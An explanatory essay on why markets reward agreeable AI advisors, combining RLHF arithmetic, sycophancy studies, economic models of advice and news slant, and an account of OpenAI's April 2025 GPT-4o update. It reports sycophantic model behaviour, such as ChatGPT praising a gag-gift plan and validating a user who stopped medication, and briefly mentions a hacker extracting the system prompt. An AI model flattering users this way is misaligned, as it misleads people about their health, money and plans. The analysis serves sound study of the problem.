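# Market incentives for agreeable AI advisors and how they might be countered

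## What agreeable advice is and how AI advisors are trained and sold

AI advisors are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people consult about their health, money, work and relationships. Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the evidence or the user's interests warrant. A company that sells advice may gain customers, good ratings and return visits when its model tells people what they hope to hear.

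In April 2025, a user told ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", and credited the user with having thought through production, safety, marketing and positioning. According to the title of the user's Reddit post, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted the reply as his favourite example of what a recent update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, had done to the model. The passage he quotes includes no price, no sales estimate and nothing about the risk of losing the $30,000. The user may well have been teasing, but someone with real savings and a slightly better idea could have received the same answer.

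Advice can be warm without being agreeable, as when a friend says kindly that a plan will lose money, and a curt reply can still endorse a mistake. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes three chatbots that had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style but differed in how much they agreed with the user: one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned them.

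Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement and builds an automatic grader around that definition. The grader first gives the user's claim a label, such as valid, refuted, unsupported, contested or a matter of values. It then places the model's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the reply as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Leaving out a relevant objection can count as such a failure. Strongly challenging a valid claim is the opposite error, so a model that argues with everyone would not solve the problem.

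A good advisor is instead candid, saying what it believes is true and useful even when that is unwelcome. OpenAI asks for this in its published rules for its models. The version in force in 2025, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), told the model to act as a "firm sounding board" when users want their work criticised, and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". The October 2026 revision, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), likewise faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The pressure towards agreeable advice comes, however, from how companies train models and decide which ones to release.

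### From ratings to behaviour

To build an AI advisor, a company first trains a network to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Next, the company collects preference feedback, in which people rate answers, click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies. It can use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores replies by how much it predicts people would like them. The advisor then writes replies to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

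In a commercial product, the score combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's rules, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

A small lean in the ratings can turn into a large change in behaviour, and the arithmetic is worth following. Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

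P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a model changes when training favours high-reward replies but penalises departures from the original model. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

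Training amplifies raters' preferences, so the direction of even a slight preference matters a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, raters compare a reply that endorses a user's mistake with one that corrects it, and choose the endorsement 55% of the time. By the formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.2. Suppose the model endorsed such mistakes 30% of the time before this stage, that all endorsing replies earn the same reward and all correcting replies the same slightly lower one, and that β is 5. After training, the model endorses the mistake about 54% of the time. If the raters had preferred correction by the same margin, the rate would have dropped to about 14%.

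The early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from a public set of human comparisons on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. All else equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs or if it was truthful. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive.

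Sharma and colleagues then took 266 common misconceptions and prepared, for each, a convincing reply that agreed with the mistake and truthful replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained why the user was wrong above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each, so the experiment is a stress test and a poor guide to how often ordinary raters go wrong.

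Later findings do not fit well with the simple explanation that people just like flattery and models learn it from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used their grader on three large collections of human comparisons to measure how much more often people chose the more validating reply than the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where people compare models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margin was often widest where agreement was appropriate anyway.

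A weak average preference for agreement can hide strong preferences in particular datasets and on particular prompts. When the user had made an invalid claim on a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Shapira and colleagues found similar variation in publicly downloadable reward models. They wrote prompts containing a user's error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

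Who rates a reply probably matters a good deal. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to mark down a reply that corrects it. If they are right, this is awkward for the industry, because a user who gives a thumbs-up during a conversation is rating a reply to their own prompt, and a popular product collects huge numbers of these ratings at little cost.

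Replacing human raters with AI ones does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than that of versions whose judges were told to suppress those values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, whereas values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that AI judges can encourage inappropriate agreement, but doesn't measure how often they do.

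### Choosing which version to release

Training usually produces several candidate versions of a model, and the company has to choose one. It can run an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond. In 2025, OpenAI said it first put a candidate through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by expert staff, and safety checks. It then released the candidate to a small share of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

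Usage patterns, or engagement metrics, measure how much people use a product, such as the share who come back each day or the time they spend. They are attractive because they are objective, cheap to collect and closely tied to revenue. A company that sells monthly subscriptions needs people to keep coming back. But a user may return because the advice was good or because the conversation was pleasant, and the return rate does not show which.

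Release decisions can therefore produce sycophancy even if training adds none. Choosing the candidate model that users like best is the same kind of selection as choosing the top-scoring reply from a batch. If the candidates differ in how much they agree with people, and agreement even slightly improves the metrics used to compare them, repeated rounds of selection will favour more agreeable models without anyone at the company intending it. AI companies are well placed to measure whether agreement does improve those metrics. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials drew up questions about whether companies had run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour, looking at growth, retention or conversion to paid accounts, and whether executives' pay depended on user growth or daily messages.

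Features that help a product retain users can also make its advice more agreeable. Many assistants now remember details about the user, which makes them more useful and harder to leave. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Why buyers cannot easily check advice

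This matters mainly because advice is often what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot verify its quality even after using it. Diners, by contrast, know by the end of the meal whether a restaurant was any good, so a bad restaurant loses its customers.

The problem begins before the purchase, because people ask for advice when they do not know the answer. The raters in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools, so they were in roughly the same position as an ordinary user asking about an unfamiliar subject, and their judgment got worse as the questions got harder. A user who holds the mistaken belief, as these raters did not, has a further reason to favour the wrong answer.

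Time does not necessarily help users judge the advice either. Suppose the user with the gag gift invests the $30,000 and loses it. Even sensible new businesses often fail, so the loss proves little about the advice. Candid advice that prevents a failure tends to leave no evidence that it was right. If an advisor had talked the user out of investing, the user would have kept the money but might still believe that an overcautious machine had stopped a good idea. Any outcome feedback (later information about whether the advice was right) also arrives months after the thumbs-up, when the company has already trained on it.

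People also seem to take agreement as a reason for confidence. In one of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 participants discussed a personal situation with either an affirming chatbot or a neutral one. Those with the affirming chatbot rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about their next steps. The two groups' ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. These personal dilemmas had no known correct answers, so nobody, including the participants, could tell which group got the better advice.

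Users who ask for code or a sum will often notice within minutes when an AI advisor has wrongly agreed with them, because code runs or crashes and a sum is right or wrong. Advice about business plans, quarrels with a spouse, symptoms and manuscripts is much harder to check.

### Flattering the client and serving the payer

Human advisors have long worked under similar pressures, and their record is the best evidence on what restrains them. Using this evidence requires separating two biases that look alike from outside because both produce overly favourable verdicts.

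Advisee-pleasing bias flatters the person who receives the advice, as when a financial advisor goes along with a client's bad hunch to keep the account. Payer-pleasing bias serves a third party who pays the advisor, at the expense of whoever relies on the advice. Most well-known financial scandals involved payer-pleasing bias. Around 2000, analysts at investment banks recommended the shares of companies whose banking business their employers wanted, and investors who followed the recommendations lost money. Credit-rating agencies collected their fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated.

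Most AI sycophancy is advisee-pleasing. The person ChatGPT praised for the gag gift was its own user, and no novelty-goods manufacturer had paid for the compliment. (An advisor that lived on advertising could acquire the payer-pleasing bias as well.)

This difference affects which remedies could work. An investor misled by a conflicted analyst got advice he never wanted, and he will be angry when he finds out. Telling him who pays the analyst gives him a reason to discount the advice, and cutting the tie between analyst and payer addresses the cause. But when a user has been flattered and enjoyed it, telling him that the company profits from pleasing him tells him little he did not know. There is also no outside payer to remove, because the incentive comes from his own approval. Competition for customers could even reward flattery, though it might punish an advisor who betrays them.

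Competition could also push AI advisors towards accuracy. Switching from one to another takes a minute, and a company known for empty praise might lose the people who need to be right, such as programmers, doctors and investors. This is reputational discipline, the pressure to be accurate that comes from losing future business when users notice errors. Its strength depends on how often users notice errors, which economists have tried to capture in formal models, and on how much they mind. The question is whether competition between AI advisors rewards agreement and, where it does, which correctives (changes in the market, in company practice or in law) would make candour profitable.

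## When a market rewards advisors for agreeing: the economic models

Economists developed much of the theory of agreeable advice by studying employees and newspapers, long before people could ask chatbots for advice. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why employees might tell a boss what he already thinks, even when he doesn't want flattery. The boss needs an estimate of something, such as the cost of a project, and asks an employee to investigate. Careful investigation is hard work, so the boss wants to pay more for it. But if nobody will ever learn the right answer, he can judge the work only against his own rough guess.

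*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who pays an employee a larger bonus the closer the employee's estimate comes to his own. This is sensible at first, because careful work tends to produce an estimate near the truth, and the boss's guess is probably near it too. Suppose the boss privately guesses that a project will cost $1 million. The employee investigates, concludes that it will cost $1.4 million, and then learns of the boss's guess. The employee now earns the largest bonus by reporting $1 million, which gives the boss his own guess instead of the result of the investigation he paid for.

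Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees' reports honest, even if they then work less hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. They may be right about contracts, but a thumbs-up button is far from optimally designed. A person who rates a chatbot's reply without being able to check it is in the boss's position, and the reward model trained on those ratings serves as the bonus.

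The post on Overcoming Bias also objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known, whereas a sensible boss in Prendergast's model hides his until the report is in. The post suggests that real bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Users of AI advisors have a more innocent reason to reveal their opinions. It is hard to ask for help with a plan or a quarrel without showing which answer one hopes for, so the advisor doesn't need to guess what the user thinks.

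### Readers who enjoy confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from a blunter assumption, which is that people like to hear that they are right. Their newspapers never invent facts. They slant a story by leaving some facts out, and readers dislike heavy slant but also dislike news that clashes with their beliefs. In simplified notation:

reader's satisfaction = value of news − c × (slant)² − k × (story − belief)² − price

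Here c measures the dislike of slant and k the taste for confirmation. If k is zero, newspapers report the facts straight whether there is one of them or two, and competition only makes them cheaper. If k is positive, the story that pleases the reader most is a compromise between the facts and the belief:

story = (c × facts + k × belief) / (c + k)

For example, a reader might expect the economy to grow by 4% when the data indicate 1%. If c and k are equal, the best-selling story gives that reader the impression that growth will be 2.5%.

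Suppose a second newspaper enters the market. If all readers share the same belief, neither paper can win customers with more accurate stories, because readers would enjoy them less. Both papers print the same slanted story and compete on price, so readers get as much slant as before but pay less.

Competition can make slant worse when readers disagree. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper that serves them all slants towards the middle, at 0. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, further out than even their most extreme readers. They move apart because similar papers have to undercut each other on price, while papers that are far apart can both charge more. Competition therefore divides the market, and the average reader gets more slant than under a monopoly. Someone who reads both papers is well informed, however, because each prints the facts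 that the other omits.

The shared-belief case, in which competition only lowers the price, is the better guide to sycophancy in AI advice. Users disagree about politics, and chatbots with opposite leanings could divide them up much as newspapers do. But when users ask about their own manuscripts, business plans and quarrels, most probably share the belief that they are more or less in the right. A second chatbot that caters to this belief will leave out the same objections as the first, so consulting both adds little. A chatbot can also side with both parties to the same quarrel because it writes a new reply for each user, whereas a newspaper has to print one story for everybody.

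All of this depends on k, the taste for confirmation. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume this taste based on earlier psychological research, but experiments on AI users can measure it directly.

### Customers who want only the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005) showed that a source can profit from agreeing with its customers even when they want only accurate information. The customers in the model cannot tell directly how good a source is. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor judgment. A newspaper that cares about its reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to hold back surprising stories, including true ones.

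The model carries over to advisors with little change. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a plan is sound. Half of all advisors are always right. The weaker half reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and for now they report whatever they conclude. The user does not know which kind of advisor she has. The more confident she is that it is the better kind, the more business it gets.

Start with how often each kind says "sound". The better advisor does so whenever the plan is sound, which by the user's reckoning is 80% of the time. The weaker advisor does so when the plan is sound and the analysis is right, or when the plan is unsound and the analysis is wrong:

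0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

So the better advisor says "unsound" 20% of the time and the weaker one 26% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the user's belief that she has the better advisor. It started at 0.5, and after each verdict it becomes:

after "sound": (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.74) ≈ 0.52

after "unsound": (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.26) ≈ 0.43

If the user never learns whether the plan was sound, a weaker advisor who concludes that it was unsound does better by not telling her. Weaker advisors do contradict her more often, because nearly a third of their warnings are false alarms, so the user has made no mistake in reasoning.

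Weaker advisors will not suppress every warning, though. If they did, only the better advisors would ever say "unsound", and the user would trust that verdict completely. The market settles where both verdicts are equally good for an advisor's reputation, which requires the weaker advisors to say "sound" 80% of the time, just as the better ones do. Gentzkow and Shapiro give a formula for the share of warnings that they must turn into approval. With p for the user's confidence and q for the accuracy of the analysis, it is:

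(2p − 1)(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%

A weaker advisor would catch 90% of bad plans if it were honest, but it now catches about 69%. For a user who is only 60% sure of her plan, the share of objections it suppresses falls to about 5%. Users who are surest of their plans are therefore the least likely to hear an objection, though they need it most.

Now let the truth come out every time, before the user decides whether to come back. Any advisor that turns out to be wrong must be a weaker one, so its reputation drops to zero. If weaker advisors report honestly, an advisor that turns out to be right has a reputation of:

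0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Consider again the weaker advisor whose analysis says "unsound". If it starts from the same 80% belief as the user, the chance that the plan really is unsound is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The advisor now does better by being candid, since it can expect a reputation of 0.69 × 0.53, or about 0.36, if it says "unsound" and 0.31 × 0.53, or about 0.16, if it agrees with the user.

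Outcome feedback can have this effect even when it isn't guaranteed. Agreeing raises the advisor's reputation by about 0.08 if the truth stays hidden and lowers it by about 0.20 if the truth comes out. If business rises in proportion to reputation, candour brings in more business than agreement once the truth has roughly a 30% chance of coming out. Advice about computer code meets that threshold fairly easily, but advice about a marriage may not.

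Feedback works less well when the advisor is not very good. Lower the accuracy of the weaker advisor's analysis from 90% to 60%. A warning now leaves only a 27% chance that the plan is unsound:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

An advisor that turns out to be right has a reputation of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.63. Saying "unsound" therefore earns 0.27 × 0.63, or about 0.17. Agreeing earns 0.73 × 0.63, or about 0.45, so it is again the better choice for the advisor, even though the truth always comes out.

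The table shows the reputation a weaker advisor can expect after its analysis results in "unsound", if the user assumes that advisors report honestly.

| Accuracy of the analysis | Truth stays hidden: agrees | Truth stays hidden: warns | Truth comes out: agrees | Truth comes out: warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

When the 60% advisor answers "sound", it is giving its honest best guess, because its analysis is too weak to outweigh the user's 80% confidence. It would be unfair to call this flattery, and Gentzkow and Shapiro would not count it as bias. But the analysis has raised the estimated chance of failure from 20% to 27%, and the user can't learn this from a one-word verdict. An advisor that gave probabilities could report the increase.

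The weaker advisor's incentive to distort its analysis disappears as that analysis approaches perfection, which suggests that this kind of sycophancy should fade as AI models improve. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model gives no reason to expect the same when customers have a taste for confirmation, since even a perfectly informed newspaper in the model slants its stories.

Suppressing warnings can leave everyone worse off, including the advisor, because users will pay less for less informative advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that, when the better kind of advisor is rare and the distortion does not vanish, a rule that forced honest reporting would raise the advisor's profits without harming customers. The advisor would like to promise candour, but once it has a warning to give, it does better to withhold it, and the user cannot detect this. AI companies might therefore welcome an outside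 check that made such a promise believable, though this reason would not apply if users are paying for the pleasure of agreement.

### When a rival exposes the error

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition reduces slant, but only because rivals supply outcome feedback. When one newspaper breaks a story, the others find out what really happened and report it to protect their own reputations. With more newspapers, a reader is more likely to see the correction, and with enough of them the slant disappears. If one owner controls all the newspapers and they share one reputation, none contradicts another, so adding more doesn't reduce the slant.

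The rivals in this model know the truth for certain by the time they report, but a second chatbot asked about the same business plan usually does not. Because its own analysis is imperfect and the user is still 80% sure, it has the same reason to agree as the first chatbot. Two apps built on one company's AI model would be even less useful as a check, for much the same reason that two newspapers with a single owner would be.

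A mixed audience can also keep a newspaper honest. If half its readers lean one way and half the other, any report that impresses one half puts off the other, and the newspaper gains nothing by distorting the facts. But readers may instead split into two camps, each with its own slanted newspaper. A chatbot that answers each user separately has no mixed audience.

*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows how much competition can achieve when users recognise good answers. In its model, each user picks at random among the providers whose prediction for that user is correct. With two providers, a provider's market share is half the sum of the share of users it gets right and the share that only it gets right. A provider that is right for 80% of users, including 20% whom its rival gets wrong, therefore gets half the market. This gives providers a strong reason to serve users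 whom their rivals get wrong, sometimes at the expense of overall accuracy. In the experiments, the share of users with at least one accurate provider reached its maximum with only a few firms. The result depends on users being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one when they choose, which people asking for advice often cannot do.

### AI providers with aims of their own

A company that supplies an AI advisor may care about what users do as well as whether they come back. It may want them to buy a product, for instance, or vote a certain way. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked when competition between such companies gives a user good advice even though none of them fully shares her aims. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's:

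user's payoff ≈ w₁ × (provider 1's payoff) + … + wₖ × (provider k's payoff) + a constant

The weights must be nonnegative and add up to one, and the two sides may differ by at most a small error ε, whatever the user does and whatever the facts are.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI advisors sponsored by drug companies. In a simplified version with two companies, each advisor's objective gives full weight to the patient's recovery and adds a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Averaging the two objectives leaves recovery at full weight and makes the bonus the same whichever drug the doctor picks. The bonus then can't affect the choice, so the average is perfectly aligned with the doctor's objective, even though neither advisor's is.

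The proof covers the version in which the user tries all the advisors and then settles on the one that serves her best. Suppose the market is in equilibrium, meaning that no provider could gain by changing its model. Any provider could have offered the ideal advisor for this user, and she would have switched to it if her present advice were clearly worse. Since no provider gains from making that offer, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. The weighted average of their payoffs is therefore at least as high in the present outcome as in the ideal one. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so she falls short of ideal advice by at most 2ε.

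The drug example works only if the doctor always prescribes something. If the right treatment is sometimes no drug at all, every sponsor still prefers a prescription, and averaging cannot remove a preference they all share. Flattery is the same kind of problem. Suppose every provider wants the user to do well but also gains a fixed amount whenever she goes ahead with her own plan, perhaps because contented users renew their subscriptions. Every weighted average then includes the full gain, however many providers there are. If their aims are identical, it is an equilibrium for all of them to give the advice that best serves those aims. A provider that switched to full candour would win the user but, by its own standards, be no better off, because she might drop the plan. A user who is already 80% sure needs no persuading, so the providers can leave out anything discouraging.

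Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of imperfect models comes closer to a target than any single model does. They had an AI model reword one instruction in 100 ways, and used each wording to produce a slightly different judge of 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single judge, and in a similar test on film ratings, the best mix had over 70% less. But a simple average of the film judges did worse than the best single one. Averaging would have cancelled most of their errors if those errors were independent, so the judges probably shared some. The researchers could find good weights because they had the right answers, which a user choosing between chatbots doesn't have.

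Two assumptions limit how well the theorem applies to today's market. In the model, users judge correctly how well each advisor would serve them, and providers care about what users do but not about being chosen. Real AI companies care a great deal about being chosen, which should strengthen the result if users pick the advisor that helps them most, and reverse it if they pick the one that makes them feel best.

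A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users with different aims. A similar condition still guarantees everyone good advice if each provider can tailor its model to each user, but the guarantee can fail completely if each provider must offer everyone the same model. In the paper's example, two providers serve two users. Each provider wants a different user to know the truth, but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Any single model that informed one user would also inform the other, so both providers reveal nothing. With tailored models, each user could learn the truth from the provider that wants to inform her.

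Personalisation therefore helps in Collina and colleagues' theory, but in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it would remove the restraint that comes from a mixed audience. Collina and colleagues assume that users know how useful each advisor's answers are to them, so a tailored model attracts users by being more useful. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that customers have to infer quality from the answers themselves, so a tailored answer can attract them just by matching what they already believe. The second assumption seems more realistic for advice that users cannot check.

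### What the models predict

Reputation-based and taste-based models both predict flattery where the truth stays hidden, but they differ where the truth comes out quickly and people badly want a particular answer. Sport is one such case, and Mullainathan and Shleifer expected local newspapers to support local teams. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked this against the *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds. The editors picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often, with no sign of favouritism overall. *Boston Globe* writers were somewhat kinder than average to the local Patriots, but favoured another team more. Weather forecasters, whose mistakes are obvious within a day, are very reliable. When they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time.

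These tests are small, and a pick that readers can check on Monday is easier to keep unbiased than the tone of the article around it. Still, they suggest that quick feedback can limit the effect of readers' taste for confirmation. For AI advisors, this means sycophancy should be mildest where users can quickly check the answer, even when they badly want a particular one.

What would change users' choice of advisor depends on why they favour agreement. If they take agreement as a sign of quality, credible figures on how often each advisor is right should shift their choices, because those figures are better evidence of quality. If they simply enjoy agreement, many will read the figures and keep the same advisor. The same person may well have both motives.

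More competitors should make AI advisors more candid where users can check answers, or where providers are biased in different directions, as rival drug companies are. If every provider gains from the same flattery and nobody learns the outcome, the models give no reason to expect more competitors to increase candor. Stock analysts and credit raters have long competed for business under similar conditions, so they offer a way to test that prediction.

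## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and for years had little reason to count customers. That changed after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Nick Turley, who had joined that summer to develop products, described the change to the New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 he was in charge of ChatGPT, and the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

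An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But people may also come back for the praise. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that had done well on this measure and withdrew it within days.

### How OpenAI chose the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. They report that engineers made many new versions of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, each with a slightly different training recipe. Engineers kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

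HH then went through the hands-on staff trials, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

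OpenAI confirmed most of this in the post-mortem it published on 2 May. It wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that it launched the update because users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, a decision it called "the wrong call". But it also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the team discussed the problem there and left it out of its formal findings. If the three employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

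The evidence that users were more likely to return daily with HH comes only from employees, since OpenAI did not say how HH affected usage. Neither account gives the size of HH's lead, so it could have been large or barely detectable.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law cites a report of a more worrying exchange, in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

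Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What went wrong in training

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

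OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to these signals, but some invented numbers show how changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply three points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the candid reply's lead is:

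0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

The candid reply still wins. Now suppose that better memory makes the flattery more personal, so that the thumbs signal favours it by five points instead of three:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

The flattering reply now scores higher, and training makes it more common. Without the thumbs signal, the same improvement in memory would have left the candid reply a full point ahead. Engineers who tested either change alone would have seen candour win both times. (OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.)

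The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this message, and that it told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI's post-mortem does not list the prompt as a cause, although the company's first remedy was to change it.

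OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences long before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, traced the practice to the original GPT-4o of May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. People involved said the method was known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but the number of daily users rose by what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

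This is some of the most direct evidence that training on users' preferences brought in business. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from sycophancy, because the same training could also have made replies clearer, friendlier or better laid out.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's published rules already prohibited its models from flattering users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore compared candidate models on preference and usage, which flattery can improve, without measuring flattery itself. The only check was the opinion of a few experienced testers, which OpenAI overruled.

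In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on trials, improve its A/B tests, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The most demanding promise was to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Keeping that promise could mean withholding a model that users like and return to. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

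OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery after a week or two. It will help less when users never discover that the advice was bad, because they may stay satisfied for years.

### How much the complaints achieved

One could see this as a success for the market. Customers complained about a bad product, and the company was embarrassed. Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The company withdrew the product in less than a week, and few regulators could have acted so fast.

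But the pressure on OpenAI came from bad publicity. There is no sign that it was losing customers, and in the A/B test HH had brought more people back each day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and nothing in either account suggests that most users agreed with them. OpenAI might have kept the update much longer if it had waited for usage to fall.

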